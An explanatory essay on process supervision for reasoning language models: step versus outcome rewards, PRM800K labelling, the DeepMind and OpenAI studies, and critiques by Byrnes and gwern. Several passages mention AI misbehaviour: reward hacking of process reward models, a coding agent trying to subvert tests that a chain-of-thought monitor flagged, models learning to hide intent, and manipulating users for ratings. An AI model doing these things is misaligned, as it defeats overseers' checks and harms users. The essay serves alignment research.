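# Process supervision as a limit on new or superhuman reasoning methods

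## How rewarding steps differs from rewarding answers

A modern language model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. A developer can train the model to reason by rewarding only the final answer. Under process supervision, the developer also rewards individual steps in the working, and a judge (a person or another model) decides which steps earn the reward. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI followed with harder problems and far more human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

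If a judge has to approve each step, does the model lose the chance to find methods that the judge would not recognise? And if it does lose something, is the gain worth the loss? People who work on this give three answers:

- Critics think the loss is real, and that it grows as models become able to outdo their judges.
- Some defenders think the cost is small, or even negative, because models with step-level feedback get more answers right.
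- Other defenders grant the cost and would pay it. They prefer a weaker model whose reasoning people can check to a stronger one whose reasoning they cannot.

### The two rewards

Reinforcement learning on a chain of thought is large-scale trial and error. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because each word comes from a random draw. A scoring rule gives every attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of better attempts more probable and the text of worse ones less probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per problem and measured how many of the group's standard deviations each score was above or below the group's average. If half the attempts are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one of the 16 is right, it gets nearly +4, so a rare success has a strong effect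 on the model.

What the scoring rule looks at is the difference between the two kinds of training. Write $x$ for the problem, $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for the steps of the chain of thought and $y$ for the final answer. An outcome reward, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

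The formula does not include the steps, so a model earns the same reward for reaching $y$ by any route, including one that no person would have thought of. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, but added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. That second reward depended only on layout, not on what the reasoning said. Reinforcement learning like this, with outcome rewards and no constraint on the reasoning, is answer-only training.

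Rewarding only the final answer gives a crude signal. If a forty-step solution goes wrong at step 38 and reaches the wrong answer, it scores 0, and the algorithm makes all forty steps less probable, including the 37 good ones. A solution that makes two errors but reaches the right answer by luck scores 1, and the algorithm makes those errors more probable.

A process reward, which Bista also defines, adds up one score for each step:

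$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, given the problem and everything the model has written so far. The algorithm can now tell which step went wrong. But a step that the judge marks down costs the model reward even when it leads to the right answer, and the critics' whole case starts from that possibility. (Developers can also add the two rewards together, which makes a hybrid reward.)

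Training produces too many steps for any team to pay people to read them all. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million chains of thought. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human labels and use them to train a process reward model, or PRM, which then scores steps automatically. But a PRM is itself a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that it can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that scores well without being good.

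In Bista's version, the PRM outputs a probability $q$ that a step is correct, and the reward for the step is $\log q$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is the logarithm of the chance that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions with the same product. With made-up numbers, ten routine steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 multiply to 0.18. A single low score therefore gives an otherwise excellent solution a low total, whether the step is wrong or just unlike the PRM's training data. The product also slightly penalizes longer solutions, a bias that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge.

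### How people labelled 800,000 steps

OpenAI released the labels from its 2023 study as PRM800K. The team tuned the base version of GPT-4 to put each step on its own line, then used it to write solutions to problems from MATH, a standard collection of difficult school mathematics. Human labellers read each solution from the top and marked its steps positive, neutral or negative. The team then trained a PRM to predict these marks. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

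Several design choices affect which steps the PRM could learn to accept. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one path. This choice favours unusual methods. (Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did give their annotators a reference solution.) Two other choices work against such methods. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative, so if they wrongly rejected a step, nothing later in the solution could show that it was sound. GPT-4 also generated all the solutions in that phase, so an unfamiliar step, meaning a valid step of a kind the judge has rarely or never seen, could enter the data only if GPT-4 produced it.

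The team also chose to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. It ran ten rounds of this and retrained the PRM between them. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach a correct answer, although about 73% of the labelled steps are correct. PRM800K therefore has many plausible mistakes and relatively few complete correct solutions, which makes it better for teaching a PRM to catch errors than for teaching it the range of ways to solve a problem correctly.

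*Let's Verify Step by Step* describes the neutral label in two different ways. Its main text uses the label for ambiguity, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, while its appendix uses it for a step that is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress. The labellers' instructions, which the blogger xlinker1 has transcribed, match the appendix. They call the three labels Great, Okay and Bad, and include a worked example in which the task is to solve $x^2 + x = 0$.

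| Step in the solution | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The equation is equivalent to $x(x+1) = 0$ | Positive | Correct and useful |
| If $x$ is not 0, divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$ | Positive, perhaps neutral | Nothing false, but the case $x = 0$ is left hanging |
| Answer: $x = -1$ | Negative | Incomplete, since $x = 0$ also solves the equation |

An outcome reward would give this solution 0, so the algorithm would discourage the sound factorisation in the first line along with the rest. The step labels mark the error where it occurs. A companion example in the instructions shows the opposite failure, in which a flawed solution reaches a true conclusion. The task is evidently to prove that every root of the equation is a whole number. The solution finds $x = -1$, notes that −1 is a whole number, and ends the proof there. A check on the conclusion alone would pass it, but the instructions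 mark the last line Bad because the solution never dealt with $x = 0$.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the methods for labelling steps into human, automated and mixed, with a trade-off between how faithful the labels are and how many a team can afford. One automated method, the Monte Carlo estimate, has the model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Another, PRIME, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, derives an implicit step reward from outcome labels and needs no separate annotation. Neither method needs a person to recognise that a step is good, but a Monte Carlo estimate will underrate a good step that the model cannot yet continue correctly.

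Lean is a programming language in which software checks every line of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives each tactic, a single command in the proof, its own reward based on whether Lean accepts it. Lean applies the same rules to unfamiliar tactics as to familiar ones. The critics' worry therefore applies only to process rewards from judges whose approval depends on what they have seen before, which means people and the PRMs that imitate them.

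### Three uses of a judgment about a step

Arguments about process supervision often go wrong because developers use step judgments for quite different purposes.

One use of a process reward model (PRM) is to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only for this and deliberately left reinforcement learning of the generator out of the study. Their generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM ranked them, and the team checked whether the top one was right. It was right more often than when a reward model trained on final answers did the ranking. One example problem was to simplify $\tan 100^\circ + 4 \sin 100^\circ$, which takes several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious. The generator succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were correct, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. The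 ranking did not make the generator any more likely to find a correct solution.

A process reward model (PRM) can also be used to reward steps during training, and only this use can directly change which methods a model learns. In a system built by Uesato and colleagues, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer. They then trained the model on the steps the PRM had picked. The other 95 candidates at each step were discarded without testing where they led. A system like this can therefore reject an unfamiliar step that scores low, even if the step would have worked.

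Selecting among a model's finished solutions leaves its methods unchanged only as long as nobody trains the model on the selected ones. That step is easy to take, and it turns the ranking into a training signal. DeepSeek's pipeline for R1 includes a stage of this general type, in which the company filtered the model's own outputs and trained on those that remained.

The remaining use is to read the chain of thought without rewarding anything. OpenAI gave a coding agent a partly written program and told it to make all the tests pass, while a second model monitored the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though researchers worry that changes in training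 could remove this advantage.

Rewarding a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to read for oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes OpenAI's advice to other developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models, because a model under such pressure can learn to hide its intent. A developer may therefore refuse to reward approved reasoning because it wants oversight. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used step scores only to select among solutions, so its results do not show what happens to a model's methods when those scores become its reward.

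### Approval and readability

Process supervision, as people usually describe it, requires that a judge approve each step and that a person be able to follow the text. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) links the two on the grounds that a model that follows a human-approved process is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning. That is plausible when people approve the steps, but reasoning can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

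Steps can be approved without being readable to people. Lean, for example, checks every tactic of a proof even when few people could read it. Steps can also be readable without being approved. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, so for R1 it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward makes the text easier to read but doesn't check any step, so a chain of thought written entirely in the target language would earn the full reward even if every step were wrong. If such a reward lowers accuracy, the loss comes from requiring readability and is weak evidence about whether step approval excludes new methods.

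Researchers also measure how easily a less capable reader can follow the reasoning and spot its errors. They usually call this legibility and measure it separately from correctness. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses text length, repetition, how often the model backtracks, and whether a weaker model can successfully continue a half-finished chain of thought. A text that does well on all of these may still not show the reader what drove the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step contributed to the result and then tested whether the text alone revealed this. It did so reasonably well in wrong answers but hardly at all in correct ones.

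PRM800K combined the two demands in one label. Under the instructions that xlinker1 transcribed, a Great step must be correct and take no more than about 30 seconds to verify. A step is Bad if the labeller needs pencil and paper to check it, or if it rests on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick web search. A Great step should also be among the "reasonable things a smart human might try", but a failed attempt can still be Great if the dead end was not obvious in advance.

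A valid but terse step therefore gets the same mark as an arithmetic error, and a PRM trained on these marks cannot tell the two apart. If the PRM later rejects a good step, the cause may be an unfamiliar method or just a poor explanation. A fuller explanation would fix the second problem, but it might not help a method that the labeller would never have thought reasonable to try.

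## The case that step approval limits a model to what its judges recognise

A judge scores a step before anyone knows where it leads, so the score has to rest on what good steps have looked like in the past. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, criticise this kind of scoring more generally in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that "human prejudgement", where an expert scores an action without measuring its effects, usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't discover a better strategy that the expert underrates.

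They would instead use grounded rewards, which depend on what happens after the action. People can supply these too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good gives grounded feedback, but an expert who scores the recipe in advance is judging it without seeing the result. In mathematics, checking the final answer is roughly like tasting the cake, and approving each line is like scoring the recipe.

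Silver and Sutton also imagine training a model on human reasoning from earlier periods. A model trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in theistic terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world. A judge from 1725 would presumably have marked down any step that made time depend on the observer.

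They cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* as an example of reinforcing steps that match human examples. That is a loose description, since OpenAI's labellers had no reference solution to match the steps against. Training for approval limits a model less than training it to match human examples, because the model can go beyond what people would write to anything they accept when they read it, and people often accept ideas they would never have had themselves.

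The same distinction applies to *DeepSeek-R1*, which offers critics a hypothesis about imitation. It argues that models taught to replicate human thinking are "inherently capped" by the examples people provide, and so miss better, non-human ways of reasoning. DeepSeek therefore skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions for R1-Zero, hoping that unrestricted reinforcement learning would find new ways of reasoning. It also decided against PRMs, but the reasons it gives are reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. Because people found R1-Zero's output hard to read, DeepSeek went back to training on thousands of examples of human-style thinking for R1, and accepted a slight loss of performance from its language reward.

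### What a judge outside the project cannot see

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more detailed case in 2023. He was responding to a version of process supervision favoured by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In that version the AI works in a sealed environment, with no internet access or human contact, and prints a proposal whenever it wants something done outside. Now and then an auditor scores a proposal before anyone carries it out. That score is the only training signal, and it adjusts only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous proposal. (Researchers now also call this MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".)

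The design is meant for safety. If the real effects of an action never feed into the reward, training can't reinforce an AI for quietly gaining money or influence. Byrnes agrees that the design would deal with this particular danger, but he objects to its alignment tax, the capability that a developer gives up for safety.

An AI trained this way is motivated only to make its next proposal look good, not to make the project succeed. Byrnes thinks this makes it much stranger than an unmotivated employee, who still expects to face next week's meeting. He gives three reasons to expect poor results.

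The auditor lacks the context to judge the AI's proposals. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent idea, but only someone closely involved in the design could tell. To train the AI well, the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it, not just confirm a good one when it comes along. Byrnes thinks the work would go badly unless the auditor more or less redid the project.

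The auditor also can't tell what the AI needs to find out. In another of his examples, an AI working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure about the legal limits on laser intensity and asks to buy a $225 safety standard. The AI may already know those limits. The auditor can check only whether a person would be unsure, so training favours requests that look informative to the auditor over requests that would clear up the AI's own confusion.

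Finally, the auditor can't approve a good action when the reasons for it are beyond human understanding. Byrnes says slow, careful audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss, but he doubts they would remove it.

These problems apply to differing degrees when rewarding steps in a chain of thought. Missing context is less of a problem in school mathematics, where a PRM is given the whole problem and every earlier step, than for an agent that has spent days in a large codebase. Requests for information rarely arise in a self-contained maths problem. The problem of reasons people can't understand applies fully, and may be worse, because ordinary process supervision scores the thinking itself, while Karnofsky's design lets the AI think in any way it likes between proposals. However, a hybrid reward gives some credit for the right answer, which Karnofsky's design deliberately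 withholds.

Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI of 2023, which was not very good at working things out for itself. He expected it to become very high as AI approached the ability to transform the world, perhaps so high that an AI under this kind of supervision could do nothing significant.

He attaches some large caveats. He assumes that advanced AI will learn a model of the world, plan with it, and train one component to act while another estimates how well things are going, which is roughly how he thinks the human brain learns. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models, which are the systems developers now train with process rewards. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he hasn't tried hard enough to find. He gives reasons for the tax to grow as models surpass their judges, but doesn't estimate its size.

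### Move 37

Byrnes gives a move in Go as an example of a good action taken for reasons people don't grasp. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it broke professional convention about where to place a stone, and commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Expert players said about AlphaGo's style in general that their teachers would have slapped their wrists for such moves.

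AlphaGo learned from human games and also from playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on winning. (A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.) If professionals had scored each move as it was played, they would probably have given this move a low score, and training on their scores would have made similar moves rarer.

The story shows that experts can misjudge an excellent move on first sight, but not how often they do, and the quality of a training signal depends on that frequency. The commentators were also reacting live, with no explanation from AlphaGo and little time to study the position. A judge with an afternoon to study it and a strong Go program might well have approved the move.

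### Capable, faithful or readable

The pseudonymous writer gwern gets to a similar place by thinking about what text can hold. People hope that process supervision will give them superhuman ability, a transcript that faithfully records the thinking behind each answer, and a transcript that people can read. According to gwern, developers can have only two of these at once:

- If the model is superhuman and the transcript is faithful, people will not be able to follow it in full.
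- If the transcript is faithful and people can follow it, it records thinking with human flaws, and the model is no better than that thinking.
- If the model is superhuman and the transcript is readable, the transcript is a simplification or a falsehood, and the real work happened elsewhere.

The example is a chess endgame table, a database that gives the best move in every position with only a handful of pieces left. Programs build it by working backwards from the final positions. It covers far too many positions for any set of principles to explain. A commentator may be right that a move gets the rook into play, but the same could be true of several losing moves. The only complete reason for the move is the tree of all possible replies. A judge who wanted a short, sound reason for each move would have to reject most of the table or accept reasons that don't explain the moves.

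gwern adds an observation about Go programs. As they improve, they agree with human experts more and more often, until they overtake the experts and start to agree less. If language models follow the same curve, human approval will be a good guide for a long time and then turn into a bad one. This fits Byrnes's forecast of a tax that is near zero at first and large later, and it means that cheap process supervision today would be poor evidence about its cost in future.

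The endgame table is an extreme case, though. It stores the results of an exhaustive search, so it contains no reasoning that anyone could have written down. A mathematical proof may be very hard to find, but it breaks down into steps small enough to check. The trade-off therefore looks strongest for skills like judging a chess position and weakest for proofs. It also matters only to someone who insists on superhuman ability. One person replied to gwern that a human-level system with faithful, readable transcripts would already be useful for safety research.

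If gwern is right, a model that needs approval for its steps could keep using an unfamiliar method and write a conventional justification for it. The limit may then not reduce the model's accuracy, but the judge would be approving a justification that doesn't describe how the model reached its answers.

### A worked example with ten steps

Neither Byrnes nor gwern puts a number on the limit, but some simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. The figures here are invented.

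Suppose a solution has ten steps and earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the judge approves every step. All the steps in a right solution are valid. The judge approves a familiar valid step with probability 0.98 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.85, and decides each step independently. The model knows two ways to attack the problem. The familiar route reaches the right answer half the time. The new route reaches it 90% of the time but includes $k$ unfamiliar steps. If $p$ is a route's chance of reaching the right answer, then

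$$\text{expected reward} = p \times 0.98^{\,10-k} \times 0.85^{\,k}$$

| Route | Chance of a right answer | Chance that all ten steps pass | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| New, 2 unfamiliar steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| New, 4 unfamiliar steps | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| New, 5 unfamiliar steps | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| New, 10 unfamiliar steps | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

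If the new route has two unfamiliar steps, it earns more reward than the familiar route, and training will favour it. If it has five or more, it earns less, even though it is right almost twice as often, and training will push the model back towards the worse method. This happens even with a judge who approves 85% of unfamiliar steps.

The new route wins as long as its advantage in accuracy is greater than its accumulated disadvantage in approval:

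$$\frac{0.90}{0.50} > \left(\frac{0.98}{0.85}\right)^{k}$$

The left side is 1.8, and the right side passes 1.8 when $k$ is a little over 4. The result depends heavily on the false-rejection rate, the share of valid steps that the judge marks as wrong. If the judge approved unfamiliar steps 95% of the time, a route made entirely of them would earn 0.54 and win easily. At 50%, a single unfamiliar step would make the new route lose.

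The disadvantage also compounds with each step. If the judge approves 98% of familiar steps, a wholly new ten-step route beats the familiar one only if the judge approves more than about 92.4% of its steps. Over a hundred steps, with the same chances of a right answer, that threshold rises to about 97.4%. Modern chains of thought are long, so under an all-or-nothing rule even a slight prejudice against unfamiliar steps could decide which method a model learns.

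The filter is weaker, however, where familiar methods rarely work. If the familiar route reached the right answer only 5% of the time, it would score about 0.04, and the wholly new route would beat it with 0.18. The two would score equally if the familiar route succeeded about 22% of the time. So on these numbers the judge mostly blocks improvements on methods that already work tolerably well, and lets through new methods for problems that had seemed out of reach. This is more encouraging than the critics' picture, but it depends on the approval rate staying at 0.85 on the hardest problems. The rate may be lower there, because those are the problems where a judge is most likely to have trouble following the reasoning.

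The limit is absolute only if the judge never approves unfamiliar steps, because then a single such step reduces the reward to zero, however well the method works. If the judge approves such steps even rarely, a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the rejections.

### How the scores are combined

The example uses a harsh rule, in which one rejection cancels everything, but developers have tried others. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) compared the average, product, maximum and minimum of the step scores as training rewards. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on AI agents for data analysis, names the sum and the mean as the typical choices. To rank finished solutions, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores from some PRMs and takes the minimum from others.

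The choice makes a great difference to unfamiliar methods. Suppose the PRM gives graded scores, 0.98 for each familiar step and 0.85 for each unfamiliar one, and the developer multiplies the combined score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected rewards are then:

| Rule | Familiar route | New route, 2 unfamiliar steps | New route, 10 unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
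| Minimum | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Under the minimum or the mean, the new route wins however many unfamiliar steps it has. The minimum charges for unfamiliarity once, and the mean never lets the charge build up. (This depends on graded scores. If the judge can only pass or fail a step, the minimum is 1 only when every step passes, which is the all-or-nothing rule again.)

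Milder rules for combining step scores let more errors through. Under the mean, a solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one glaring mistake at 0.2 still scores 0.91. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a model trained on summed step scores learned to produce only "thinking" steps, which scored well, without ever solving the problem. Training on the minimum avoided this. A developer who picks a rule to protect unfamiliar steps therefore has to check whether it also rewards mistakes or steps that never lead to a solution.

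All of these figures assume that the reward gives some weight to the right answer. If the reward consists only of the judge's scores, as in Karnofsky's design, the new route gets no credit for reaching the right answer more often. Its average score is 0.85 to 0.97, below the familiar route's 0.98, and the product and the minimum of the scores also favour the familiar route as soon as the new route includes one unfamiliar step. The critics' case is strongest against process rewards that leave out the outcome.

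### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

The worked example treats each rejection as independent of the others. A real judge, and a PRM in particular, is more likely to reject the same kind of step every time it appears.

Errors that fall evenly on all solutions do surprisingly little harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that wrongly rejects right solutions at one fixed rate and wrongly accepts bad ones at another. Learning goes in the right direction as long as

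$$J = 1 - (\text{false-rejection rate}) - (\text{false-acceptance rate})$$

is above zero. A checker that rejected 15% of all right solutions and accepted no wrong ones would have a $J$ of 0.85. Since it would treat familiar and new methods alike, it would slow the model down without steering it to either. The critics need a judge who is harder on unfamiliar steps than on familiar ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately faulty checker. One version of the checker rejected any right answer that contained a common piece of formatting code. The models first stopped using the code, then learned the arithmetic, and finished about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi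 (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe a harsher version of the experiment, in which the checker rejected right answers written in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

This offers some reassurance to defenders of process supervision, because consistent false rejections need not lower the final result. But the models avoided rejection by switching to another format or language that worked just as well. If the judge rejects the reasoning method itself, the model will learn to avoid that method too, and lose the accuracy that came with it. Gupta and Joshi also report that performance levels off when false rejections cover an entire domain, because the model has no accepted alternative there. These experiments checked final answers rather than steps, so they show how models respond to a consistent bias but not whether step judges have one.

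Consistency also changes the meaning of the 85% in the worked example. Suppose a PRM always accepts 85% of the kinds of unfamiliar step and always rejects the other 15%. A new method that needs two new kinds of step then has a 72% chance of always passing and a 28% chance of never earning any reward. A method that needs ten has a 20% chance of always passing. The average reward is the same as before, but the PRM now either accepts a given method every time or never does. A developer who looked only at the PRM's average accuracy could not tell which methods it had ruled out.

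### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic holds for any judge, but whether it describes real training depends on several matters of fact:

- Judges must reject valid unfamiliar steps more often than valid familiar ones. The gap between 0.98 and 0.85 is invented, and measured false-rejection rates vary a great deal from one judge to another.
- The model must try the new method at least occasionally during training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces now and then, so if answer-only training would not have found the method either, step approval has cost nothing.
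- The new method must be hard to put into steps that the judge accepts. If a longer explanation would win approval, the model can learn to write one, and the price is extra text. The endgame table has no such explanation, while a proof usually does.
- The judge must stay behind as the model improves. Developers can retrain a PRM on the model's newer solutions, and they can give human judges more time, better tools and AI assistance. Byrnes's forecast of a very high tax assumes that such help will fall short once a model understands things about the world that its supervisors don't.

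## The case that supervising steps costs little or pays for itself

The critics compare step approval with training on outcomes, which is impossible for many important tasks because nobody can supply the outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun based their case on this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), published by Ought, which was developing the AI research assistant Elicit. To train a model on its forecasts of what a vaccine will do over thirty years, a developer would have to wait thirty years for the first reward. Government policy and AI safety research pose much the same problem. But outcomes are plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so developers who train only on outcomes will improve AI fastest at the tasks where society needs the help least.

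In some fields, people already judge whether something will work without seeing outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, excludes studies that are biased or not randomised, and summarises the rest. A judge can score each step without finding out whether the supplements helped.

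For tasks like these, the limit that critics describe matters less, because a model limited to reasoning that good judges recognise is still better than one that nobody could train for the task at all. But the argument assumes that the task splits into parts that make sense separately, and that judges can recognise a good part. The second assumption is very hard to check without outcomes, and a panel could spend years approving a style of forecasting that does no better than chance. One reader of the post objected that people don't yet know the right processes, and that setting them in advance could limit a model's creativity. Another would rather use scarce human supervision to specify outcomes better.

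Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. For example, a developer can train a model to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area, while judging each layout decision would take detailed expertise. On this view, the lack of a good outcome measure is a good reason to supervise steps in policy or forecasting, but not in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Yet nearly all the experiments use mathematics or logic, because a direct comparison needs tasks where both kinds of feedback are possible.

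### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran their comparison on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers calculated that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled this to get the right answer, 12.

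| Training | How the team chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards, starting from five worked examples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then step rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
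| Imitation, then rewards from a model trained on answers | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The study is best known for finding that both kinds of supervision give similar answer errors. That result is based largely on the top two rows. But in that comparison, "process" supervision means training the model to imitate human solutions rather than approving steps the model wrote itself. It also used hundreds of tokens of human text per question, while supervising only the answer used one to four.

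The runs that began with imitation are closer to the critics' question, because the team then rewarded the model's own attempts. Adding step rewards gave slightly fewer wrong answers than adding answer rewards, 17.6% compared with 20.2% when both used a majority vote to choose a solution. The table's figures for these runs also reflect different ways of choosing a solution. So step rewards did not visibly reduce accuracy on these problems. The reasoning error rates are much less certain. The 19.8% in the top row could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to spot the mistake.

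Step scores also helped identify questions the model should skip. When the imitation-trained model skipped the 30% of questions on which the PRM had the least confidence, the model's error rate fell roughly fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error rate of the model trained on answers alone fell about threefold.

The reward model in the bottom row of the table was trained without step labels, only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this should happen when correct steps largely determine the outcome and the text offers no easier way to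 predict it. Mathematics often meets both conditions, but Uesato and colleagues warn that other fields may not. For instance, an assistant might get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### Harder problems and a "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result in 2023. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the solutions their PRM ranked first were right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM's top-ranked solutions were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other model.

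*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) described step supervision as having a negative alignment tax, because it appeared to add capability. OpenAI's summary added the qualifier "at least in the math domain". *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using about eight times as much pre-training compute, while the fine-tuning used only about 0.001% of the pre-training compute. Those figures leave out the work of the people who labelled 800,000 steps.

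The large comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The answer-trained model was trained on about ten times as many, while the PRM's were picked to expose its mistakes. The team ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways: by marking steps up to the first error, by judging whether the whole solution was sound, and by checking the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think scale also explains why DeepMind, which had fewer than 10,000 step labels, saw so little difference, since a few step labels do about as well as a lot of answer labels.

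All of these results come from ranking finished solutions, where a PRM can wrongly reject many correct solutions without lowering its score. If 200 of the 1,860 candidates are correct, the PRM could reject all the correct solutions that use unfamiliar methods and still get full credit by ranking one conventional correct solution first. In training, those rejections would have changed what the model learned.

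Even the advantage in ranking depends on the PRM. *SPRM* (2026) compares several PRMs with a majority vote among the candidate answers. On one set of problems, the vote reached 72.0% with the most candidates, while a PRM trained on OpenAI's step labels stayed at 59.2%. The paper's own PRM beat the vote when there were few candidates but only matched it when there were many.

### Whether step labels save data

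*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from one score per solution doesn't need far more data than learning from a score for each step, even though a single score is a cruder signal.

In their setting, a learner has $n$ recorded solutions of $H$ steps each, where $H$ is called the horizon. Each step has a true reward that the learner can't see, and each solution comes with only the total. The learner looks for step rewards that fit the totals, much as someone might work out the price of each item in a shop from a pile of receipts that list the items but show only the sum. It can then use these estimates to predict how well a new strategy would do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

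$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers. To keep the error fixed, $n$ has to grow with the cube of $H$, so solutions twice as long need about eight times as much data. That is a large increase, but this polynomial growth is far slower than if the data needed doubled with every extra step.

The coverage term $C$ measures how well the recorded solutions cover the steps that the new strategy takes. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, of how often the strategy takes a step to how often the recorded solutions take it. If the strategy always takes a step that half of the recorded solutions take, the ratio for that step is 2. Suppose a task has 20 choices, the good strategy always picks the option that the recorded solutions pick half the time, and the situation at each choice is the same whatever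 came before. Then $C$ is 2, although only about one recorded solution in a million ($2^{20}$) makes all 20 good choices. Theorists had expected learning from outcomes to depend on the one-in-a-million figure, but Jia and colleagues showed that it can depend on $C$ instead.

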